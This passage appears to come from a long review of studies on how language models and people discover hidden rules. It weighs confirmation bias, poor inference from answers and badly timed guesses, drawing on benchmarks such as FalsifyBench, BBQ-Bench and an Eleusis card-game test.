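In June 2026, Bertolazzi and colleagues published the most detailed study of these relations in language models. They built their *FALSIFYBENCH* games from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns into categories and subcategories. In the 100 games they used, the hidden rule is one of five broad categories: animals, plants, food, body parts or artifacts (objects made by people). The three opening items come from a much narrower category. A game about body parts, for example, starts with a thermoreceptor, a lateral line and a third eye, all sense organs.

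In each query, the solver submits three items with its current hypothesis and its reasons for choosing them. It gets a yes only if all three belong to the hidden category. Queries and guesses both count toward the limit of twenty turns. A separate copy of the same model answers the queries, judges the guesses and labels each query as a positive or negative test.

The twelve models that played solved between 12% (GPT-5-Nano) and 75% (GPT-5.2-Chat) of their games. Confirmation bias here means the share of a model's tests that were positive, averaged over games. It was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66% and 82% for models that don't reason at length before answering, the best of which solved 41% of its games. Models with a higher share tended to solve fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). The difference also appeared within models, so general ability is less likely to explain all of it. GPT-5.2-Chat,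 for example, made 20% positive tests in the games it solved and 50% in those it failed.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 1,200 games, allowing for differences between models. For an average model, the coefficients imply an 88% chance of success if all tests are negative, 47% if half are, and 10% if none are. This association is very strong, but the regression doesn't account for the hidden category. Artifacts were by far the hardest category, with success rates between 0% and 30% for most models, and also had the most positive tests. Part of the association may therefore exist because artifact games are hard for some other reason, such as how varied artifacts are.

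Wrong answers to the queries are another possible cause of failure. The regression showed no clear effect, but a person had checked only one query and one guess per game. For most models, between 85% and 95% of the checked answers were right. If 90% are right and errors are independent, about two-thirds of games with ten answers would have at least one error, and checking two answers per game would miss most of the errors. Wrong answers may therefore still have mattered for the less reliable models.

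### What the solvers believed at each turn

Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini compare the hypothesis in every query with the hidden rule to see whether negative tests were the right choice. For nearly all models, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the queries, as they had intended. The exception was GPT-5.2-Chat, whose hypotheses more often partly overlapped with the rule.

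The share of queries that proved the current hypothesis wrong ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. Its correlation with the share of positive tests was −0.94. The construction nearly guarantees this, because no positive test can disprove a hypothesis that is too narrow. Disproving hypotheses wasn't enough to find the rule, since GPT-OSS-20B did it most often but GPT-5.2-Chat solved more games.

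Of Llama 4 Maverick's tests, 82% were positive, but it also made 6.9 guesses per game. The reply "incorrect" therefore partly replaced the negative tests that other models used to expose wrong hypotheses.

Hypotheses that partly overlapped with the rule were more common in failed games. For GPT-5.2-Chat, their share of queries was 27 percentage points higher in failed games than in solved ones. Many failed games, including 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's, also had at least one hypothesis about the words themselves, such as their spelling or number of syllables. However, failed games last all twenty turns, while this model solved games in fewer than six on average, so failed games gave it many more chances to try such a hypothesis. A solver may also turn to spelling because its better ideas have already failed.

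One of GPT-5.2-Chat's failures shows how little negative tests can achieve by themselves. The rule was "artifact", and the opening items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The model made nine negative tests and five positive ones. It learned from a yes to gear, spring and pulley that the items need not be electrical, and later from a yes to desk, sofa and lamp that they need not be machines. Rock, tree and river got a no, possibly because of the tree alone, and the model went on to guess "non-living things", which was wrong. It also guessed "contains the letter 'o'" after a yes to chair, car and computer, although neither "chair" nor "car" contains one. It never proposed man-made objects in general.

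### How much depends on the construction

Bertolazzi and colleagues say they built the games so that negative tests would work best. Their results show that models that use such tests do better when the first hypothesis is too narrow, but not that negative tests are better in general.

A positive test can expose a hypothesis that is too broad. For example, the hidden rule is "vertebrates", the opening items are a dog, an eagle and a trout, and the solver's hypothesis is "animals". A positive test with a bee, a crab and a squid gets a no and exposes the error, while a negative test with a hammer, a lamp and a desk only gets the expected no. If 27% of a model's tests were positive, it would learn nothing about the error from the other 73% as long as its hypothesis stayed too broad. In a benchmark made of such games, positive tests could well correlate positively with success.

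The number games of Jhaveri and colleagues mix these situations because they use each of the four rules that fit an opening triple as the hidden rule in turn. A model that sees 79, 43, 31 and guesses "includes a prime" needs a positive test, such as 4, 7, 9, to discover that the rule is "all prime". The study's link between negative tests and success may therefore depend less on how the task was built. But as Bertolazzi and colleagues point out, Jhaveri and colleagues did not record how each hypothesis related to the rule, so their ratio counts both helpful and unhelpful negative tests.

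### When the answer is a full output

If the hidden rule transforms strings, the solver's hypothesis predicts an exact output for every input, and the result of any test can contradict it. The labels "positive" and "negative" don't apply, because the solver isn't expecting a yes or a no.

Two of Klayman and Ha's five relations also can't occur with string rules. The hypothesis and the hidden rule can each be seen as a set of input-output pairs, with exactly one pair for every input, so neither set can contain the other unless they are identical. A complete hypothesis about a string rule can be right, partly right or wrong everywhere, but it can't be too narrow, as "increasing by two" is, or too broad.

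The chance that a query exposes the error is the share of inputs on which the two rules give different outputs. In the opening string game, none of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings could have exposed reversal as wrong. Among four-letter strings, reversing and swapping the end letters agree only when the two middle letters are the same, so 25 out of every 26 strings would have exposed the error.

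Whether a query can expose a wrong hypothesis doesn't depend on what the solver expects or intends. A solver that is sure the rule is reversal might query `lamp` just to see `pmal` come back, but the query is still an excellent test because the four rules from the opening game all predict different outputs. Another solver might try to refute reversal with `xqz` and fail, because all four rules predict the same output for it. Before making a query, it is therefore useful to check whether the candidate rules predict different outputs.

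A surprising output also shows something about how the hypothesis is wrong. If `stone` returns `etons` instead of `enots`, the solver can see that the first and last letters swapped and the middle stayed the same. Klayman and Ha briefly suggest a similar extension for rules that estimate a quantity, where the solver should consider the expected size of an error as well as the chance of one.

A yes-or-no question about a single output, such as "does `stone` become `enots`?", falls between the two kinds of task. *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* (2011) proves that testing the predicted outcome is the best strategy when each hypothesis makes a single prediction. In the string game, `enots` had a probability of 5/8 and the other two outputs had 1/4 and 1/8. Asking about `enots` gains 0.95 bits, against 0.81 and 0.54 for the others. The most probable output always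 gives the most even split, even when its probability is above one half, because the other outputs share the remaining probability. Seeing the full output would gain 1.30 bits, so a solver that can see it doesn't need to choose which prediction to ask about.

### Where the number-game trap returns

A solver can still fall into Wason's trap if their hypothesis doesn't cover every input. For example, "It reverses three-letter strings" makes no prediction for `lamp`, so it can be true but too narrow.

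The trap returns in full when a string rule has a condition, because the condition is itself a yes-or-no rule. Suppose the hidden rule reverses only strings with an even number of letters, but the solver thinks it reverses only four-letter strings. The solver's condition is too narrow, yet `lamp`, `bird` and `frog` all come back reversed, as predicted. The solver can find the error only by testing a string that it expects to stay the same, such as `planet`, which returns `tenalp`. If the hidden rule instead reversed only four-letter strings that begin with a consonant, the solver's condition would be too broad. A four-letter string such as `iron` would then expose the error, because it would come back unchanged when the solver expected it to be reversed.

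The yes-or-no findings therefore apply fairly directly to the conditions in string rules. Whether a test that expects a yes can expose a wrong condition still depends on whether the condition is too narrow or too broad. The findings apply much less to rules that treat all strings alike. The habit behind positive testing might still hurt solvers there if it leads them to keep submitting similar inputs, but neither FalsifyBench nor the number games measured that.

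An experiment could test this with three versions of a string task:

- **Yes or no:** The solver submits strings and learns only whether each meets a hidden condition, such as having an even number of letters.
- **Conditional output:** The solver knows that the rule reverses strings that meet the condition and leaves the others alone, and it sees the output. If the task excludes palindromes, this output carries exactly the same information as the yes or no.
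- **Unconditional output:** The hidden rule treats all strings alike, and the researchers have a list of rival rules that agree with it on many inputs.

In the first two versions, the opening examples would suggest a condition that is too narrow in some games and too broad in others. The solver would write its hypothesis as a short program before each query. The researchers could then run this program and the rival hypotheses not yet ruled out on the query to tell whether the query was a positive test and whether it was wasted.

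If positive testing is harmful in itself, it should be associated with failure whether the first condition is too narrow or too broad. If Klayman and Ha are right, it should be associated with failure when that condition is too narrow and with success when it is too broad. The first two versions give the same information, so any difference between them would come from the form of the answer. In the third version, wasted queries should predict failure, but whether the solver hoped to be right should not.

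Stronger models might still both query and reason better, so the researchers should also choose the first few queries themselves in some games. They could randomly give the same model either informative or wasted queries, with the same share of positive tests in both sets. If the model succeeded more often with the informative queries, the number of positive tests could not explain the difference.

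## The view that solvers fail because they draw poor conclusions from the answers

Suppose the solver in the opening string game had also queried `lamp`. The answer, `paml`, would have ruled out reversal. If the solver still announced reversal, the fault would lie in its reasoning rather than its queries. Those who blame poor conclusions think many failures are like this one, in that the solver has enough information but misreads an answer, forgets it, or never thinks of the rule that would explain it.

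The best evidence for this view comes from tasks in which the solver doesn't choose its queries. Researchers give the solver a fixed list of inputs and outputs and compare its conclusion with the one another learner draws from the same list. If the other learner finds the rule, the list contained enough information.

### Two learners with the same examples

Geng and colleagues made this comparison in May 2025, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. That model dates from 2024, so the results are history and say little about the models of late 2026. The study used three kinds of hidden function:

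- **Programs:** 100 short programs that take a list of whole numbers. One of them returns the third number in the list.
- **Formal languages:** 46 rules for building strings, such as "some number of A's followed by the same number of B's".
- **Equations:** a formula from economics for the value of a basket of goods, *U* = (*a*₁*x*₁ʳ + *a*₂*x*₂ʳ + …)^(1/*r*), where *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the quantities. The solver sees pairs of baskets, learns which of each pair is worth more, and has to find the weights *a* and the exponent *r*.

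GPT-4o saw 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 random examples and then described the rule. Another version of GPT-4o graded the descriptions of programs and languages from 0 to 10. For equations, the score measured how close the numbers were to the true ones.

The other learner was a Bayesian program, with a different one used for each kind of function. It started with a prior that favoured simple rules, then multiplied each rule's prior probability by the probability of the examples under that rule. This shifted probability toward the rules that best explained the examples.

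With very few examples, GPT-4o was ahead on programs and languages, perhaps because it had prior information about which rules are common. But its scores stopped rising at about ten examples, while the Bayesian learners kept improving. For all three kinds of function, the variation between repeated runs was much too small to explain the difference in improvement.

The Bayesian learners had an advantage, though. Each searched a set of rules that researchers had built for that kind of task and that included the hidden rule, while GPT-4o had to consider any possible rule. The comparison therefore shows that the longer lists contained information GPT-4o didn't use, but not that a general-purpose solver could easily have used it. The plateau may also be specific to models that answer without much reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, showed some signs of continuing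 to learn from longer lists, although it didn't end up clearly ahead of the other models.

### How the wrong rules went wrong

Two people read 20 failed answers for each kind of function, all from runs with fixed examples and scoring below 2 out of 10. They found two types of failure, which are overcomplication, where the model reads too much into the data and proposes a needlessly complex rule, and overlooking, where it uses too little of the data and settles for a vague or unchecked conclusion.

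| Hidden function | Main findings among 20 failures |
|---|---|
| Programs | 17 overcomplication |
| Formal languages | 8 overcomplication, 11 overlooking, 1 neither |
| Equations | 16 overlooking |

The count for programs is probably skewed because half of the ten points for a program were for simplicity. A wrong but simple rule could score up to five points and be left out of the sample of failures.

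The failures that Geng and colleagues print in full are more informative than the counts. When the program returned the third number in a list, GPT-4o answered that the program sorts the list and returns the third-smallest number. In the first example, the list was 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 and the output was 5, but the third-smallest number is 51. Eight of the first fifteen printed examples conflict with GPT-4o's answer.

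One formal language has some A's, some B's, and then the same two runs again. GPT-4o concluded that the numbers of A's and B's had to match, although the second string on its list, `AABBBBBBAABBBBBB`, has 4 A's and 12 B's. For one equation, it wrote that it had analysed the data and tested various combinations. But its formula gives the second basket in the first pair a higher value, although the first was given as worth more.

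In all three cases, the model already had data that refuted its rule. A better list of examples would hardly have helped a solver that didn't check its rule against the first or second line.

In the fourth printed failure, by contrast, the hidden language consisted of any string written three times, such as `ABABAB`, and GPT-4o concluded that the strings were repeated patterns with a varying number of repeats. This rule is too broad, but the examples couldn't contradict it because the hidden rule accepts all of them. A Bayesian learner could still doubt this rule, since one that allowed two or four copies should have produced some strings like `ABAB` among so many examples. A solver that could make queries could refute it just by submitting `ABAB`.

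### Giving one run's queries to another

GPT-4o did better on all three kinds of function when it could choose queries. It began with ten random examples and then had between 5 and 50 rounds. The improvement could have come from better data or from choosing the queries and thinking about them.

To separate these explanations, Geng and colleagues gave the queries and answers from one run of GPT-4o to another run as a plain list. The second run did worse than the first on all three kinds of function. Both runs had the same data, so the difference can't be due to how much information the answers contained.

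They also gave GPT-4o's queries to the Bayesian learners, but the queries were not consistently more informative to them than random examples. GPT-4o therefore benefited from making its own queries even though these would often have been no more informative to an ideal learner than random examples. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, did about as well with GPT-4o's queries as with random examples, or slightly better, but it always did better with its own queries.

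In a fourth task, about the rules of a board game, choosing queries didn't help GPT-4o at all. For each query, it had to set up a position and propose a move, which may have been too complicated for it to do well.

### The same experiment with people

Psychologists call the second run "yoked" because it is tied to someone else's choices. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) explain that a yoked learner might do worse because people choose observations that test their own current hypothesis. Such observations can be very useful to the person who chose them but much less useful to an observer with a different hypothesis.

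An earlier experiment, reported in *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (Markant and Gureckis, 2010), supports this. In it, 180 students learned which of two television channels an antenna receives. Each antenna was a circle with a line through it. For half of the students, the channel depended on either the circle's size or the line's angle, and for the other half it depended on both. A third of each half designed their own antennas and saw the channel for each. Another third saw the antennas the first third had designed, in the same order, and the rest saw random ones.

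The students who designed antennas were more accurate on later test items than both other groups, whether one feature or two mattered. The yoked students did no better than those who saw random antennas. The yoked students should have had an advantage, because they saw the designers' antennas, which gradually moved toward the boundary between the channels, where an answer is most informative.

Designers who chose antennas closer to the true boundary tended to be more accurate. Yoked students who saw antennas closer to it were no more accurate, and in the one-feature task there was a slight trend toward lower accuracy. Markant and Gureckis then used each student's test answers to estimate where that student thought the boundary was. In every group, students who had seen antennas close to this estimated boundary did better, so the same antenna could be a good query for one student and a poor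 one for another.

MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the 2014 version of the experiment online. Yoked learners again did worse than those who had chosen the same data. The replication found a benefit from choosing when both features mattered, as the 2010 experiment had but the 2014 one had not. People also learned more when they saw a block of random examples before choosing their own than when they chose first, and they chose better queries after seeing the examples.

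A newer study, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), adds a third role. In it, 306 adults played a four-object version of the blicket game. In the harder half of the games, the machine switched on only if all the hidden "nexioms" were on it. One group chose tests and saw the results, and a second watched the tests and results of someone in the first group. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests.

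| Role, harder games | Found the exact objects | Chose the right one of two rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chose tests and saw their results | 69% | 82% |
| Watched another person's tests and results | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but got another person's results | 12% | 57% |

Thinking of tests was therefore not enough to produce the benefit. The last group did about as badly as someone picking two of the four objects at random, who would be right one time in six. But this result may mainly reflect confusion, because people are misled if they connect the results of someone else's tests with their own tests.

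### What the swap separates and what it leaves mixed

A solver that keeps track of every surviving hypothesis will reach the same conclusion from the same prior and the same answers, no matter who chose the queries. If a yoked solver does worse than the one that made the queries, it has therefore failed to draw a conclusion that the data supported. This is good evidence that poor conclusions cause some failures.

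However, the swap changes more than who chose the queries. GPT-4o normally wrote down its analysis as it went, but Geng and colleagues removed this text from the data they gave the second run. The second run also got all the answers at once, whereas the first could revise its hypothesis as they arrived. Among the human solvers, students who designed antennas could spend as long as they liked on each one, while yoked students saw it for only about two seconds.

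The written analysis seems to affect the scores. When GPT-4o made queries without writing any reasoning first, it scored an average of 43 for programs, 24 for languages and 35 for equations. When it could freely analyse the data once every five queries, the scores rose to 51, 35 and 38. When it wrote its hypothesis as Python code instead, the score for programs fell to 19. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conclusions, because the analysis could also have led to better queries.

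The gap between the two runs also doesn't measure how good the queries were. That requires comparing the yoked solver with a solver that gets random examples, since neither chose its data. In the 2010 antenna experiment, yoked students did about as well as those given random examples, which could mean that the chosen antennas were no better than random ones or that the yoked students couldn't take advantage of them. The designers' choices moved toward the boundary, which suggests the second explanation.

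A fairer version of the swap would give the second solver one answer at a time and ask for a written analysis after each. In another run, the second solver could receive the first solver's notes along with its data. If the notes closed the gap, the lost reasoning was the problem; otherwise, it's more likely that the queries didn't fit the second solver's own hypotheses.

### Ten models and twelve students

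In January 2026, Wu and colleagues published results for more recent models on the twenty hidden functions of *BBQ-Bench*. In each round, a model made one or more queries, wrote up to 300 words of notes, and predicted the outputs for a set of test inputs. It solved the task if every prediction was right. Otherwise it continued, for up to 20 rounds with strings and 30 with numbers. Only the notes and the list of queries carried over to the next round. Models could run Python code.

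Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first out of ten models, succeeding in 74 of 80 attempts (92.5%), with four attempts per task. GPT-5.1 was second, and both did better than 12 first-year students at MIT. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than the students. String tasks were harder than numerical ones overall, and the models' scores varied more on them.

The ranking is rough. Some models played each task only twice, and the comparison with the students is uneven. The students had to describe the function in words, while the models only had to predict outputs and sometimes picked up the rule from the test inputs.

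Wu and colleagues suspect that models often fail because they settle on a false hypothesis too early. A model would notice something after a few queries, commit to one family of rules, and not reconsider. The false belief then stayed in its notes from round to round, influencing both what it queried next and how it interpreted the answers.

Their graphs of tasks solved against queries used also suggest that the models have different weaknesses. GPT-4.1 was ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash in the first half of the queries but fell behind in the second. One explanation is that GPT-4.1 was better at seeing a pattern in little data but worse at collecting more data. Most models also solved fewer new tasks as they went on, but this would happen even if every query were equally useful, because the easy tasks get solved first.

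### Sorted strings and a missed contradiction

The clearest case of early narrowing is GPT-4.1 on a string task. The hidden rule moves the alphabetically lowest letter forward by one, the second-lowest by two, and so on, so `abc` becomes `bdf`. GPT-4.1's hypothesis was that the shift depends on position instead, with the first letter in the string moving by one and the second by two. Both rules give the same output for `abc` and any other string in alphabetical order.

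GPT-4.1 submitted one sorted string after another, and each answer seemed to confirm its false rule. But these queries could not distinguish that rule from the hidden one. The query `cab` would have done so, because the hidden rule gives `fbd` and the false one gives `dce`.

Near the end of its 20 queries, GPT-4.1 submitted an unsorted string, which began with `zyxw`. This was a good test of its false rule. For `zyxw` alone, the false rule predicts `aaaa`, because it moves z by one, y by two, x by three and w by four, and all of them land on a. The hidden rule gives `dbzx`. The answer to the query contradicted the false rule, but the model didn't detect the contradiction.

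This one run contains both kinds of failure. The model's queries were poor until the unsorted string, which made its belief in the false rule understandable, but after that it drew the wrong conclusion. Wu and colleagues think the accumulated evidence for the false rule kept the model from seeing the problem. But the function always returns the same output for the same input, so one conflicting answer refutes a rule, however many earlier answers agreed with it.

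### Did the extra queries do harm?

On the same task, Wu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4.1 would have done better with fewer data. The task comes with a few sample inputs and outputs, and the model once found the rule from these alone. In another attempt, it failed after 50 queries. They followed this up with three experiments:

| What GPT-4.1 had | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| The samples only, one guess | 200 | 13 |
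| Up to 20 queries, with notes | 10 | 4, after 3, 7, 9 and 17 queries |
| Up to 50 queries, without notes from earlier rounds | 10 | 1, from the samples alone |

The model got 6.5% of its guesses right when it worked from the samples alone. In the ten trials with notes, it guessed after every round, and only 4 of a reported 182 guesses (2.2%) were right. The study concludes from these rates that the extra data harmed the model.

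The same results look very different when counted by trial. GPT-4.1 found the rule 6.5% of the time with a single guess from the samples and 40% of the time when it could make up to 20 queries, about six times as often.

That comparison overstates how much the queries help, because a trial also includes many more guesses. If the model had made 20 fresh guesses from the samples, each with a 6.5% chance of being right, at least one would have been right about 74% of the time (1 − 0.935²⁰). By this standard, 4 out of 10 is poor, but ten trials are very few and the 6.5% is uncertain. If the true rate were 3.5%, which 13 successes in 200 don't rule out, 20 fresh guesses would succeed only about half the time, and 4 out of 10 would be unremarkable.

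The rate per guess is also misleading because guesses within a trial depend on each other. A model that is wrong in round five will often make the same guess in round six. Failed trials also contribute the most guesses because they go on the longest. A model that guessed once from the samples and then repeated that guess for 20 rounds would succeed in 6.5% of trials, but fewer than 1% of its guesses would be right, even though the extra data had no effect on it.

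The reported totals are also hard to reconcile with the trials. The study reports 182 rounds for one experiment, but six failures of 20 rounds and successes after 3, 7, 9 and 17 rounds add up to 156, or 166 if the model also guessed before its first query. For the experiment without notes, the study reports 219 rounds, but nine failed trials of 50 queries should have about 450. Several queries per round could explain why the second total is lower than expected, but not why the first is higher.

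The third experiment tested whether the notes caused false ideas to spread. Without them, GPT-4.1 never found the rule after making a query, in nine trials of up to 50 queries each. Fresh guesses from the samples would nearly always have succeeded by then, so something about the longer list of data probably did make the guesses worse, or at least more repetitive.

This experiment also suggests that the notes were useful. The model found the rule four times after making queries when it had notes, but never without them, even with a higher limit. With so few trials, the difference could be chance, but it fits the swap experiment, in which GPT-4o learned less from the same data without its written analysis. Perhaps queries help these models mainly when they can write down what they conclude from each answer and return to it later.

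### The reply from the query-choice view

Those who blame poor queries can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the failure begins with the choice of inputs. If every input is a sorted string, a solver can reasonably conclude that shifts depend on position, so the mistake comes from poor data rather than poor inference.

Another task in *BBQ-Bench* supports this reply. The hidden rule counts the letters that come later in the alphabet than all of their neighbours. GPT-5.1 decided early that only repetition mattered and submitted many strings made of a's and b's. After 100 queries, its leading idea was about whether the string contains `ab`. In strings of a's and b's, the rule can only count a single b next to an a, so most strings with a count above zero contain `ab`. With more varied letters, the idea would have looked much less promising.

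The reply also fits the evidence that extra data did harm. If GPT-4.1's extra queries were mostly sorted strings, their answers made the false rule look better, and the samples alone were less misleading. Wu and colleagues could have tested this by giving the model 20 unsorted strings with their outputs. Success would have suggested that the model's choice of queries was the problem, while failure would have suggested that it drew poor conclusions from the answers.

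But poor data can't excuse a rule that contradicts the data. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o gave a third-smallest number that wasn't in the output, or why GPT-4.1 kept its rule after `zyxw`. The plateau in the study by Geng and colleagues is also hard to blame on queries, because the model made none. (The small gain from ten extra turns on Yin and colleagues' ciphers fits either view.)

Two studies from the second half of 2026 show that both problems can occur together. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) uses a game in which solvers build scenes from coloured blocks and learn whether each fits a hidden rule. AI agents built on models such as GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra won 8% to 36% of the 28 games. People won 73% of the six games they tried. Agents that relied on vision-language models proposed scenes that were less informative than random ones, which is strong evidence that their queries were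 poor.

But people were also better at inferring the rule, particularly when it was complex. An agent could label scenes correctly without finding the rule. One agent, which tracked the probabilities of rules that the model Qwen3.8-27B proposed, predicted 81% of the labels correctly but won only 16% of its games. Some agents had a separate problem reading the images. An agent that mistakes a wedge for a pyramid can reason perfectly and still propose a rule that conflicts with the true scene.

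In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had a program do most of the inference for the model. Their solvers had five experiments to find out which of 20 mechanisms a chemical reaction followed. After each experiment, the program fitted all 20 to the data and reported how well each one fit. The score depended on whether the true mechanism had the best fit at the end, so a model could raise it only by choosing better experiments.

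Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of ten models, outscored both a fixed set of spread-out experiments and a standard optimisation method. A program that could simulate the mechanisms before choosing experiments scored higher still. The choice of queries therefore matters even when conclusions are drawn automatically. Kuroki and colleagues also had language models grade the solvers' written reasoning. Weaker models were often good at updating their beliefs but less reliable at designing experiments and predicting how the mechanisms would differ in those experiments. Two chemists' ratings supported the grades for prediction well, but supported those for design less consistently.

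This gives some support to the query-choice view, but updating beliefs was unusually easy here. The model only had to read a list of results from the fitting program and see which mechanisms fit best. GPT-4o made its mistakes with lists and baskets in the step that the fitting program performed.

### Crossing queries with solvers

Researchers could measure how much each problem contributes by giving every solver the queries of every other solver. Geng and colleagues did part of this, as the table shows. "Own" means the solver chose the queries itself, and "given" means it received them as a list.

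| Source of the queries | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Given | Given | Given |
| GPT-4o | Own and given | Given | Given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not reported | Own | Not reported |
| A program that picks the most informative query | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The last row is the most important gap. Giving GPT-4o highly informative queries would have shown whether it failed because of its own queries or because of the conclusions it drew from the answers.

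A full version could use string rules and four sources of queries: a weak model, a strong model, random choice, and a program that maximizes expected information gain over a list of candidate rules. Each set of queries would go to both models and to a program that only eliminates refuted candidates. All solvers would receive one answer at a time, and the models would write an analysis after each answer, regardless of where the query came from. This would remove two of the differences that the swap confounds.

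In an invented example, the weak model solves 30% of the tasks with its own queries and 35% with the strong model's, while the strong model solves 80% with its own and 75% with the weak model's. Swapping the queries changes each model's success rate by five percentage points, while changing which model interprets them changes it by 45. Most of the weak model's failures would then be due to the conclusions it draws. If the weak model rose from 30% to 70% with the strong model's queries, its own queries would be the main problem. If each model did best with its own queries, the fit between query and hypothesis would matter, as it did for the students with the antennas.

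The researchers should also check every final rule against the answers the solver received. If the rule conflicts with any answer, the solver made an error of inference. If the rule fits all the answers but several rules on the researchers' list of candidates do too, the queries were insufficient or the solver stopped too soon. If the hidden rule is the only one on the list that fits, and the solver proposes a different rule that also fits, the solver and the researchers disagree about which rules are plausible, and the queries and the reasoning may both have been sound.

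No study from 2026 seems to have filled in such a table. *Playing ZendoWorld* comes closest. It runs a program-based solver on either carefully chosen or random experiments, but doesn't give these experiments to the language models. Kuroki and colleagues vary who chooses the experiments but use one program for all the fitting. Samiei and colleagues compared people in three roles but tested six language models only as solvers that choose their own tests. GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 harder games, while OpenAI's smaller o4-mini did so in 6. Giving each model the other's recorded tests would show how much of that gap comes from the tests.

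## The view that solvers fail because they commit too early or too late

A solver can choose good queries, read the answers correctly, and still do badly because it commits to its rule at the wrong time. It may commit too early and miss a mistake that one more query would have shown, or commit too late and use turns confirming a rule it already has. The solver in the opening string game committed too early, and perhaps many of the students in Wason's experiment did too.

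Most hidden-rule tasks can't measure both early and late commitment, because they penalize only one of these errors or neither. The number games of Jhaveri and colleagues penalize neither, and in the category games of Bertolazzi and colleagues the only penalty for a wrong guess is the turn it uses. The best evidence for this view comes from a card game that penalizes both errors.

### A card game that prices both errors

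Robert Abbott designed the card game Eleusis in the 1950s to simulate scientific discovery. Several players try to work out a secret rule by playing cards. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026), which Hugging Face published on 9 February, adapts the game for a single language model.

With each card it plays, the model writes down the rule it currently suspects and its confidence from 0 to 10, and decides whether to make a formal guess. The 26 rules range from "only red cards" to rules such as "after a red card the rank must not fall, and after a black card it must not rise". Each model plays every rule three times with different shuffles, for 78 rounds in total.

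A round lasts up to 30 turns. A correct guess scores 31 minus the number of turns elapsed, minus two for every earlier wrong guess. A model that guesses the rule on turn 10 after one wrong guess scores 19. To check a guess, a second model translates it into code, and a program compares it with the hidden rule over 100 random continuations of the game. The same check runs on rules the playing model holds with a confidence of 5 or more but doesn't announce.

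The first version covered 12 models. Hugging Face later added Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, bringing the total to 15, although the abstract still gives the number as 12. Gemini 3 Flash counts as two models because it appears with both low and high reasoning settings. The results below come from the 15-model version, except for Claude Opus 4.5's penalty-free score, which comes from the first. All of these models predate the leading ones of late 2026.

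Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score, 17.3, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0, Kimi K2 with 16.2 and GLM 4.7 with 15.6. GPT OSS 20B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest averages, both between 11 and 12.

Hugging Face also rescored the same games without penalties. A model gets credit on the first turn that its current rule is right, even if it doesn't announce the rule, and wrong guesses don't lower its score. The difference between this score and the real one estimates how much the model lost through bad timing.

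| Model | Score | Gain without penalties | Failed guesses per round | Turns of delay with the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.0 | 3.5 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kimi K2 | 16.2 | Under 3 | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | About 15 | Over 6 | 0.13 | 4.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | 15.1 | Over 4 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.1 | Over 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low setting | About 13 | Under 3 | About 1 | About 2 |

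GPT 5.2 Pro is the best example of this view. It eventually solved 97% of its rounds and almost never guessed wrong, but it came fifth because it kept playing cards for an average of 4.6 turns after it had the right rule. Without penalties, it would have scored more than 21, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 20.5. Kimi K2 beat GPT 5.2 Pro by about a point in the real game but would have finished about two points behind it without penalties.

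Most models instead guessed too early. They waited about one turn or less once they had the right rule, but made more than one failed guess every two rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 guessed wrong especially often. Wrong guesses can make a model lose the whole round, because play ends when the score reaches zero. After five wrong guesses, for example, the score reaches zero on turn 21.

Hugging Face combines the two losses in a "boldness index", which subtracts the points lost to delay from the points lost to wrong guesses. A model that scores near zero counts as balanced, but its timing can still be poor. Gemini 3 Flash at its low setting scores about zero because it loses about two points to delay and about two to wrong guesses. Its total loss of about four points is roughly the same as that of GPT 5.2, which counts as very cautious.

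These totals don't quite match the gains in the penalty-free version. GPT 5.2 Pro's losses add up to about 4.9 points and its gain is over six, while Gemini 3 Flash's losses add up to about four and its gain is under three. A model that finds the right rule, drops it and later returns to it would have a larger gain. Wrong guesses in rounds that a model never solves may not lower its score, which would make the gain smaller.

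### How sure a solver should be before it guesses

Suppose the model's rule is right with probability *p*, and the next card will show for certain whether it is. If the model guesses now and is right, it scores one point more than if it waits a turn. If it guesses now and is wrong, it loses two points that it would have kept by waiting. On average, guessing now therefore gains *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, points. This is positive when *p* is more than two thirds.

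At *p* = 0.6, the average gain from guessing is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 points, so the model should wait. At *p* = 0.7, it is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points, so the model should guess. Near the threshold, the wrong decision lowers the average score very little.

A model loses more points if it is wrong about *p*, the probability that its rule is right. When the models in the Eleusis test stated a confidence of 80%, their rule was often right only about 20% of the time. A guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 1.4 points on average, while one with an 80% chance gains 0.4. All the models were overconfident to some degree, except GPT 5.2 Pro at high confidence levels.

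Most models partly compensated for their overconfidence by rarely guessing when their stated confidence was below 80%. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash at its low setting guessed almost exclusively at 90% or 100%, and even at 90% Gemini guessed only a third of the time. Waiting this long is sensible for an overconfident model, but a model with accurate confidence would lose points by doing it.

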